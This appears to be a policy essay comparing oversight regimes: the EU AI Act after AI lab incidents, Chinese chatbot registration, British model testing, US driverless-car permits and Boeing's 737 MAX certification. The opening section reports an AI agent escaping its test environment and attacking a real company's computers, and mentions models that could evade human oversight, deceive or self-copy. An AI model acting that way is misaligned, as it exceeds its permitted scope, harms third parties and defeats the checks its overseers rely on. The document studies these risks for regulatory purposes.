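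Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act didn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. On this reading, a developer can run a badly contained test without breaking the Act, however much damage the test does. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*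 (2026) identifies this gap as the main legal question.

The Act might apply despite the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company's computers is acting in the real world. But the developers had meant to run contained tests, and a court might decide that an accident doesn't turn a contained test into a real-world one. The Commission has also told MLex that it will judge each incident separately, and that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. If a court accepted this, the Act would apply at the first deployment stage, where outsiders see least. It would then be harder to say which uses inside a company are still research.

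People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a third argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The notification rule gives this some support because it can require a developer to contact the Commission while a model is still in training, so some of the Act's duties evidently begin before release. OpenAI's own framework also covers some models used only inside the company, where there is a risk that they get around human oversight. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that internal risks have nothing to do with its European obligations, though it doesn't prove that the Act requires such coverage.

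Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers these incidents, because the danger comes from a model's existence, not its launch. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the existing text can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its test environment. Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the companies' reading is closer to its wording, at least for the hours before an agent gets out, when better containment would have helped.

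### Registration in China

China's main regulatory check comes when a service moves from limited use to public launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials treat general chatbots as such services. The Measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so Mender's developer could probably let its own engineers use it without filing.

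Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was one of the first to go through the process. The company presented it in March 2023 and admitted users by invitation. Baidu opened the service to everyone on 31 August with official approval, 16 days after the Measures took effect. The regulator didn't necessarily cause the whole five-month wait, since the final rules appeared only in July and Baidu was still improving the product.

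The company tests its service first, or hires a third party to do so. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, testers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the service. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer, and at most 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and two other responsible managers sign the report.

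The company applies to the CAC's local office, which checks the documents and tests the model with its own questions before the national office decides. The company's self-assessment is therefore only part of the evidence the regulator considers, whereas in the EU the maker of hiring software needs no one else's approval after completing its own assessment.

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that simply use a registered model can go through a lighter local procedure, as 105 did in 2024. The system can therefore approve services in large numbers. The CAC publishes the services it registers but not its refusals or the dates of applications, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or an average wait.

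The Measures set no deadline for the review. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company whose model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company had to guess what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process lasting months. One company's experience doesn't show what is normal, but an unexplained refusal burdens any developer. It also makes the review less effective at improving safety, because the developer can't tell which fault to fix.

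The criteria explicitly cover political content. The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and eight of the 31 risks in the technical document come under that heading. They include calls to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The Financial Times reported that many of the officials' questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, because the questions it is supposed to answer include ones about China's political system and history.

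Whether this is capture depends on the definition. The CAC is following its rules, so it is not captured if the public interest is read from the law, as Carpenter suggests. Under the wider definition, which includes serving those in political power, the political tests are a clear example of capture. The CAC can hold back a harmless chatbot because it gives accurate but unwelcome answers about the government.

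The pass marks are also a poor measure of the dangers that worried officials in Washington and London. TC260-003 tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for those abilities. Registration shows that a chatbot usually gives acceptable answers, which is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent with access to a company's network.

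### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release but cannot stop a developer from releasing one. OpenAI, for example, did not need a British official's approval to release GPT-6 Astra.

This arrangement has given Britain early access to important models. AISI had evaluated Mythos Preview by April 2026, while the EU was still asking for access until June. The EU couldn't yet compel developers to share models, so the comparison shows only that good relations can work better than a law that isn't in force. Relying on good relations is also fragile, because Britain had no legal right to insist on early access when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let US agencies test new models first.

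That month, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. The government has so far preferred to seek international agreement. In early December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that a British law could do little to limit the progress of frontier developers, since most are in the United States and China, and that it might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself against the risks.

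The day before that report of the BBC interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had argued for a stricter approach in a speech at a conference in Doha. Metreweli wants developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight models, before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Metreweli also contrasted AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. Much of that spending goes on things an evaluator doesn't need, so the ratio exaggerates the gap, but AISI still has to test models from several very rich companies on £80 million a year.

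Reynolds's worry is reasonable if a law would let officials hold up a release for months. A developer might then launch in Britain last, since it is a smaller market than the EU. The worry is weaker if the law would only require developers to provide access for a fixed period and give officials no veto. Leading developers already share models with AISI, so this duty would change little for them and mainly affect those that refuse. Access before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

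Having no AI law doesn't guarantee Britain access to models either. When the US government stopped Fable 5 in June, British customers lost access along with everyone else.

The government plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with common technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement could reach developers that a British law might not. But either country could refuse to sign, or accept only weak terms. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, is among those pressing for stronger domestic oversight.

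## Driverless cars: California's permits and the self-certifying states

Driverless cars have moved through formal stages of reduced supervision for longer than any other AI system. California requires a permit at each stage, while Arizona and Texas largely accept a company's own statement that its cars are ready. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, operates under both systems. It had about 3,000 cars in 11 cities by May 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

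### California's testing stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. A company first tests with a safety driver, an employee who can take over the car, and then with nobody in the driver's seat. After that, it can apply to deploy the car commercially. The DMV's revised rules of April 2026 set new minimums for each testing stage of 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

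Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to show that a car is safe. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have roughly four crashes with injuries per million miles. A car five times as dangerous would average one such crash in 50,000 miles, with more than a one-in-three chance of none. Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

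The DMV therefore needs other evidence. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to describe its safety case (a structured argument that the car is safe) and the evidence behind it. The case must cover equipment failures, dangerous behaviour when nothing has failed, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also submit a year of records on crashes, hard braking and, for fully driverless cars, breakdowns that left them stuck. Officials may consult outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts these requirements with the voluntary safety assessments that companies send to the federal government, which does not approve or comment on them.

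California still requires some self-certification. The company must certify that it "is satisfied" that its vehicles are safe, as the 2018 rules also required, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). If the submitted information then satisfies the DMV that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", it must approve the application. The rules don't define that phrase, which gives officials a lot of discretion, but most of their evidence comes from the applicant.

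A company needs a new approval, and normally another 25,000 test miles, to make any of seven changes. These include driving in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or in a new model of car. A new version of the driving software needs approval only if it allows one of the seven changes. The permit therefore puts tighter limits on where and when the software drives than on changes to the software itself.

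Until April 2026, California also offered no permit for autonomous trucks over 10,000 pounds, so even a company with excellent evidence could not advance there. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that autonomous trucking progressed in Texas in the meantime.

### Permits to carry passengers

A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which has separate permits for rides with and without a safety driver, and for free pilots and paid services. A company can be at different stages with the two agencies. In April 2026 the DMV let Nuro test without a safety driver, but the passenger permit the CPUC gave Nuro in May required a safety driver and did not allow fares (Awan, 2026).

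To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold a DMV deployment permit and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan explains, for example, how riders will find the right car, how its staff will respond to a hostile person nearby and how the safety measures will work for blind passengers. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, but their staff can approve later expansions if the updated plan meets the existing requirements.

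The dates in the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) show how long each review took.

| Request | Applied | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: first paid driverless service | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo: first paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
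| Cruise: expanded service | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo: Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo: further Bay Area expansion, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo: more of Northern and Southern California, new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Waymo received its first DMV permit for driverless testing in October 2018, almost five years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area of Arizona in October 2020. But San Francisco's streets are harder to drive, and Waymo didn't apply to the CPUC for paid driverless service until December 2022, so the commission's review accounts for only eight months of the gap.

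The 198-day review is harder to justify. The DMV had approved the new territory and vehicle in November 2025, and Waymo took 68 days to apply to the CPUC. In May, three months into the review, staff asked for more information about children travelling alone and about major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and staff took another three months to approve the plan. The questions were sensible, but staff could have asked them in February.

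Because the agencies divide the work, one objection also went without a proper hearing. San Diego's public transport agency worried that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for the cars' safety on the road, but the DMV had already approved the expansion. The transport agency also wanted local governments to have a say, which the commission had rejected years earlier.

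### Cruise

In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received California's first permit to charge for rides without a safety driver. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 pm and 6 am and at up to 30 miles per hour (TaxiPoint, *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*). Three months earlier, the California Public Utilities Commission had let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver (Insurance Journal, 2022).

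On 10 August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected that the cars obstructed fire engines and ambulances. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during an investigation. San Francisco asked the commission to reconsider both approvals. A court later upheld Waymo's, finding that the commission had not abused its discretion (Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* summarises the judgment).

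On the evening of 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they wanted the video to show what had happened without their commentary.

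The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under CPUC rules, this automatically suspended Cruise's passenger permit too. Cruise was back at the first stage, where it could test only with safety drivers.

Losing its permits and the trust of regulators hurt Cruise much more than the fines, which were small. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

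California's regulators had approved the service, could stop it and met with Cruise within a day of the crash, but they lacked the most important fact for more than a week because they relied on the company's presentation. The DMV found out because a second agency had also received evidence. This suggests that regulators should have a right to the raw recording, and that companies should have to send it to more than one agency. A stricter test before the August expansion might not have caught the fault, because it appeared only after an unusual crash that a human driver had started.

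The suspension also protected people outside California. Cruise was running driverless cars in Texas and Arizona, which had not required a permit like California's. It halted those cars two days after the DMV acted, without an order from either state, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

### After Cruise

The 2026 rules give the DMV more options short of suspending a company. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately reduce the company's fleet, shrink the service area, shorten the hours or require a safety driver. In August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet, and Cruise could in principle have refused. The DMV can also suspend a permit for misleading information in any submission, including reports and answers to its questions, even if the original application was accurate.

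In November 2024, the CPUC adopted new rules for reporting crashes and stoppages, which Teslarati linked to the robotaxi crash of the previous autumn. But Waymo's reports still leave room for dispute. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo told the commission that it sometimes needed an expert to review an event to know whether a stopped car had really required remote help. At a hearing in January 2026, it also claimed confidentiality for its data on the stoppages.

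In September 2026 a commissioner proposed clearer rules for ending a suspension. Under the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a company would show that the DMV had restored its permit and that it had fixed the problem. Staff could then reinstate the passenger permit, or refer difficult cases to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency wanted to limit this power to pilots with a safety driver and to suspensions that had nothing to do with safety or with misleading regulators, which would have excluded a case like Cruise's.

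### Arizona and Texas

Arizona opened its roads to driverless testing by executive order in 2015 and has never had a system of staged permits. Since 2018, a company that wants to operate without a driver has had to tell the state in writing that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails, but no official has to approve that statement.

Arizona did not require testing permits, which attracted Uber. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to get a permit, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona. It later got a California permit as well. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's safety driver was not watching the road. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, so a state without permits could also halt a company's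 tests. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, nevertheless listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

Texas has moved slightly closer to California. Since 28 May 2026, a company running a commercial driverless service has needed an authorisation from the state's own Department of Motor Vehicles. The applicant must acknowledge that each vehicle:

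- can obey traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- complies with federal law;
- can reach a safe stop if its driving system fails;
- has a title and registration;
- has insurance.

The company also gives the state police a plan for emergency workers. It does not need a minimum number of test miles or a safety case. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says the authorisation is free and never expires.

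Texas law requires the department to approve any application for an authorisation that contains the required statements. Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists no general power to refuse such an application on safety grounds. Although the state issues the authorisation, the company therefore makes the safety judgement, and officials check that the application is complete.

The department can't require much more. Dallas wanted companies to provide their crash history, and Austin wanted them to report major changes in speed or operating conditions. In Texas DMV's *Chapter 220* (2025), the department replied that the law didn't allow it to require either. A company must tell the department if it adds a car to its fleet. If it starts driving all of its cars much faster, it must report the change only if that makes one of its earlier statements or its emergency plan out of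 date.

Texas is also slower to reverse an approval. If a car has caused serious injury, or is likely to, the department must notify the company, present its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. The company can end the matter by fixing the problem and certifying the repair. Otherwise, a suspension takes effect only after a final decision against the company. Under this law, the state can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, but not for dangerous driving. Cruise might have avoided suspension under these rules by recalling its software and certifying the repair.

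These rules are still a change from the earlier Texas system, which had no authorisation that the state could withdraw. Since 28 May 2026, the public has also been able to report serious safety concerns to the Texas DMV, which announced the complaints process on 2 June in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

Tesla operates under both systems. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. EVMagz reports that state records listed Tesla Robotaxi, LLC as authorised on 28 May 2026, the day the new requirement took effect. In the San Francisco area, Tesla uses a person in the driver's seat. The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement* explains why the commission doesn't count this as an autonomous service. California's permits have therefore kept Tesla at a more supervised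 stage so far. If its system is ready, the permits are delaying it unnecessarily, but Tesla could challenge this by collecting the test miles and applying.

### Zoox and federal vehicle standards

States regulate driving, while the federal government sets standards for vehicles. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve cars before sale, but it can test them later and order recalls. Boeing's aircraft, by comparison, go through delegated certification.

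Self-certification is simple when a standard clearly applies, but many of the standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, built a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals and certified in 2022 that it complied. NHTSA questioned the basis for the certification and opened an investigation in March 2023.

In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads and closed the investigation without settling whether the company's original certification had been valid. Zoox agreed to remove its claims that the vehicles met all the federal standards. For more than two years, the company had been unable to rely fully on its own judgement, but had not received a clear refusal that it could challenge.

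California has had a milder version of this problem. Its inspection rules for passenger vehicles cover mirrors, windscreen wipers and speedometers, which Zoox's vehicle doesn't have. CPUC staff granted exemptions, and the September 2026 proposal would make exemptions unnecessary for equipment that no other law requires.

### Tesla and European type approval

In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle or system before a carmaker can sell it, a process called type approval. The carmaker chooses the authority, and one country's approval normally applies across the EU.

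In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must keep watching the road. European rules on driver assistance did not cover all of its functions, so the approval relied partly on an exemption for new technology. Such an approval at first applies only in the country that grants it, so one authority can let a system start on a small scale without committing the other 26 member states. Those states may accept the approval individually, and the European Commission, with a vote by the member states, decides whether to extend it to the whole EU.

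American customers had been using versions of the system since 2020 without any regulator's approval. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in the United States for a software update because the system could, for example, drive straight through a junction from a turning lane. European drivers avoided that fault but waited years for any benefit the system offers. The Dutch decision doesn't show that Tesla's cars can drive unsupervised, because it approved the system only for use with a human driver supervising.

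### Waymo's crash record

One of the strongest comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) counted crashes of Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, adjusting the human figures for where Waymo drives most and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

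Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. It had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Its cars had not driven far enough to support a firm conclusion about deaths.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which gains a lot from a good result. Their choice of human benchmark matters because overestimating the human crash rate would make Waymo look safer than it is. The result is more credible because Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of the counts, and because the differences are large enough that moderate errors in the benchmark would not erase them. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also supports the result. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. That study avoids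 the problem of crashes missing from police records, but Waymo was involved in it too.

If these results hold in new areas, delaying Waymo's expansion there leads to more injuries. Its cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or roughly three fewer for every million miles of human driving they replace. The 198-day review in 2026 may therefore have caused some injuries, though nobody can identify the victims. The same argument would not have justified faster approval for Cruise, whose cars had different software and a much shorter record.

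### Permits against self-certification

These data can't show whether driverless cars are safer under permits or self-certification. Waymo's results combine cities in Arizona, California and Texas, and comparing the cities would confuse the effects of the law with those of weather, traffic and street design. Waymo also uses much the same driving system everywhere, so California's rules may have made its cars safer in Phoenix, or experience in Phoenix may have prepared the system for California.

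Companies also choose where to operate. Uber moved cars to Arizona after refusing to follow California's rules, and Tesla removed the driver in Texas while keeping one in California. If crash rates turned out to be higher in Texas than in California, that might be because less cautious companies go to Texas. California's permits might also have made cars safer or simply kept less safe ones out, and the state's residents would benefit either way.

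The quality of reporting also varies. California collects records of hard braking and stuck vehicles that Texas can't demand. Federal crash reports cover both states. But in the early months of its Austin service, Tesla had the descriptions of its crashes withheld from the public data, so outsiders could count the crashes but not easily tell what had caused them.

A better test would compare the same company and software before and after a change in one state's rules, with the same reporting throughout. The new Texas authorisation is such a change, but it requires so little of companies that it may have no measurable effect on safety.

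## Boeing and the certification work that the aviation regulator handed over

An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. This delegation came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had left the safety review of that software to Boeing.

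### How the FAA delegates

For each new design, the FAA chooses which items to check itself and leaves the rest to a unit inside the manufacturer. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 authorised representatives, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. A representative examines the tests and analyses for a delegated item and decides whether the item meets the rules. The FAA is then supposed to review this work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it issues a type certificate for the design. Every finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate, and the FAA can delegate that check too.

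According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA meant to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and certify critical or novel ones itself. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA delegates certification work because manufacturers know their products best and the agency has few staff. The office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire many more engineers or approve aircraft much more slowly. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for similar reasons.

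The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme begun in 2005, Boeing appoints and manages the representatives itself, and its managers and advisers stand between them and the FAA's experts. This saved the FAA from answering many separate inquiries but made it harder for a worried representative to reach the agency. By contrast, evaluators embedded in AI companies have an outside employer but no authority from a regulator.

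### How MCAS got through

The MAX is an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The software did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

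In an early safety assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing still expected pilots to cope and did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

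In 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing later said that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new. Even if it did, its descriptions could still have misled the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings contained limited information and presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in certain conditions, so the FAA did not focus on it.

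The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up after the crashes. Across the whole project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It was supposed to decide what to delegate based on how new and risky each item was, but it relied largely on Boeing for that information about MCAS.

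In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing needed the change to meet FAA requirements for how the aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wings lose lift. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Transportation Committee found it unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps.

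The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. Neither did the office that oversaw Boeing, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans or notified that office. The FAA's test pilots knew, since the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell colleagues elsewhere in the agency. Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis to see what a failure of the more powerful system would do. The FAA certified the aircraft a year later, on 8 March 2017.

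On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that did not mention MCAS, and Boeing told airlines about the system three days later. The MAX stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

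### Why the review failed

Investigators have blamed missing information, commercial pressure, a lack of expertise at the FAA and rules that did not require a fresh review. These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies.

The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing's authorised representatives knew of several problems and did not tell the FAA.

| Year | Problem | What happened inside Boeing |
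|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | At least four representatives came to know of the result |
| 2015 | A representative asked whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 2016 | A representative doubted that pilots could counter repeated activation | Boeing found no real breach of its requirements and made minor adjustments |
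| 2017 | An alert that should show when the two sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet | A representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020 |

Representatives did not always break the rules by staying silent, because they had no general duty to report such concerns. Boeing was also not the only obstacle, since the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign. According to the technical review, information about MCAS reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments, so anyone there would have had difficulty seeing what the system could do.

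Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Across all of Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers later told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

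Commercial pressure explains the 2013 plan well, because the minutes and Boeing's tracking record mention training and cost. It explains the later silence toward the FAA less well. The representative who worried about repeated activation raised the concern only with colleagues, who dismissed it. Even a representative under no pressure might have stopped there, since nobody was required to tell the FAA.

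The FAA was certainly short of experts, and those it had seem to have lacked the information, rather than the ability, to understand the problem. The technical review found that the office overseeing Boeing had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of certification. The panel also thought that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have found the danger. They would have asked for a formal study, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

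FAA managers had also ignored good advice during the earlier certification of Boeing's 787, when an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container. The managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which concluded that no enclosure was needed. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a container.

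The House Transportation Committee calls this kind of deference regulatory capture. A survey of FAA safety staff partly supports the charge. Of the respondents from the aircraft certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of all safety staff answered the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Democratic staff wrote the House report, though the technical review and the inspector general support many of its findings.

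The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. If so, the process was inadequate. Because the MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, its certification covered only the changes and the areas they affected. FAA guidance did not adequately deal with adding new technology to an existing model.

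Of the four explanations, the rules and the missing information seem to matter most. More FAA engineers would have helped little if they had reviewed only the original MCAS. A review of the redesigned version should have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. But the reviewers might still have approved MCAS if they had assumed that pilots respond in four seconds, so they would also have needed the 2012 test result.

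### When a system changes after its assessment

Even if the FAA had carefully reviewed MCAS in 2013, it could still have approved a dangerous aircraft in 2017, because an assessment applies to a particular version of a system. Someone has to decide when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. When a regulator delegates certification work, that decision often falls to the company, which loses time and money if it calls the change significant.

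The MCAS redesign might have looked minor because the software did the same job as before, only with more power at low speed. The technical review warned that seemingly small changes can affect the whole aircraft, including the crew, and recommended evaluating each change for such effects. A useful rule might therefore require a new review whenever software gains more power to act or its supervisors get less information. Events in March 2016 would have met both conditions within a day.

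AI developers face the same problem more often. Suppose a certifier approves Mender, the software-repair agent, to change one file at a time, with a customer approving each change. The developer then lets it rewrite 50 files in one step. Mender may write code as well as before, but the customer can no longer check it properly.

A regulator could avoid delaying repairs by letting a company install urgent fixes immediately and reviewing them afterwards, provided the fixes don't give the system new powers. The company would still have to report each change so that the regulator could challenge the company's view of what counts as a fix.

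### Taking the work back and returning it

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information on systems that can operate the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the safety review of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also requires the FAA to approve individual members of the company unit that does certification work on its behalf, and bars managers from interfering with those members' work.

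These provisions address the main failures in the MCAS case, but they depend on the FAA having enough capable staff. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still had limited engineering resources and was not thoroughly overseeing Boeing's representatives. Closer FAA involvement did not remove Boeing's influence either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

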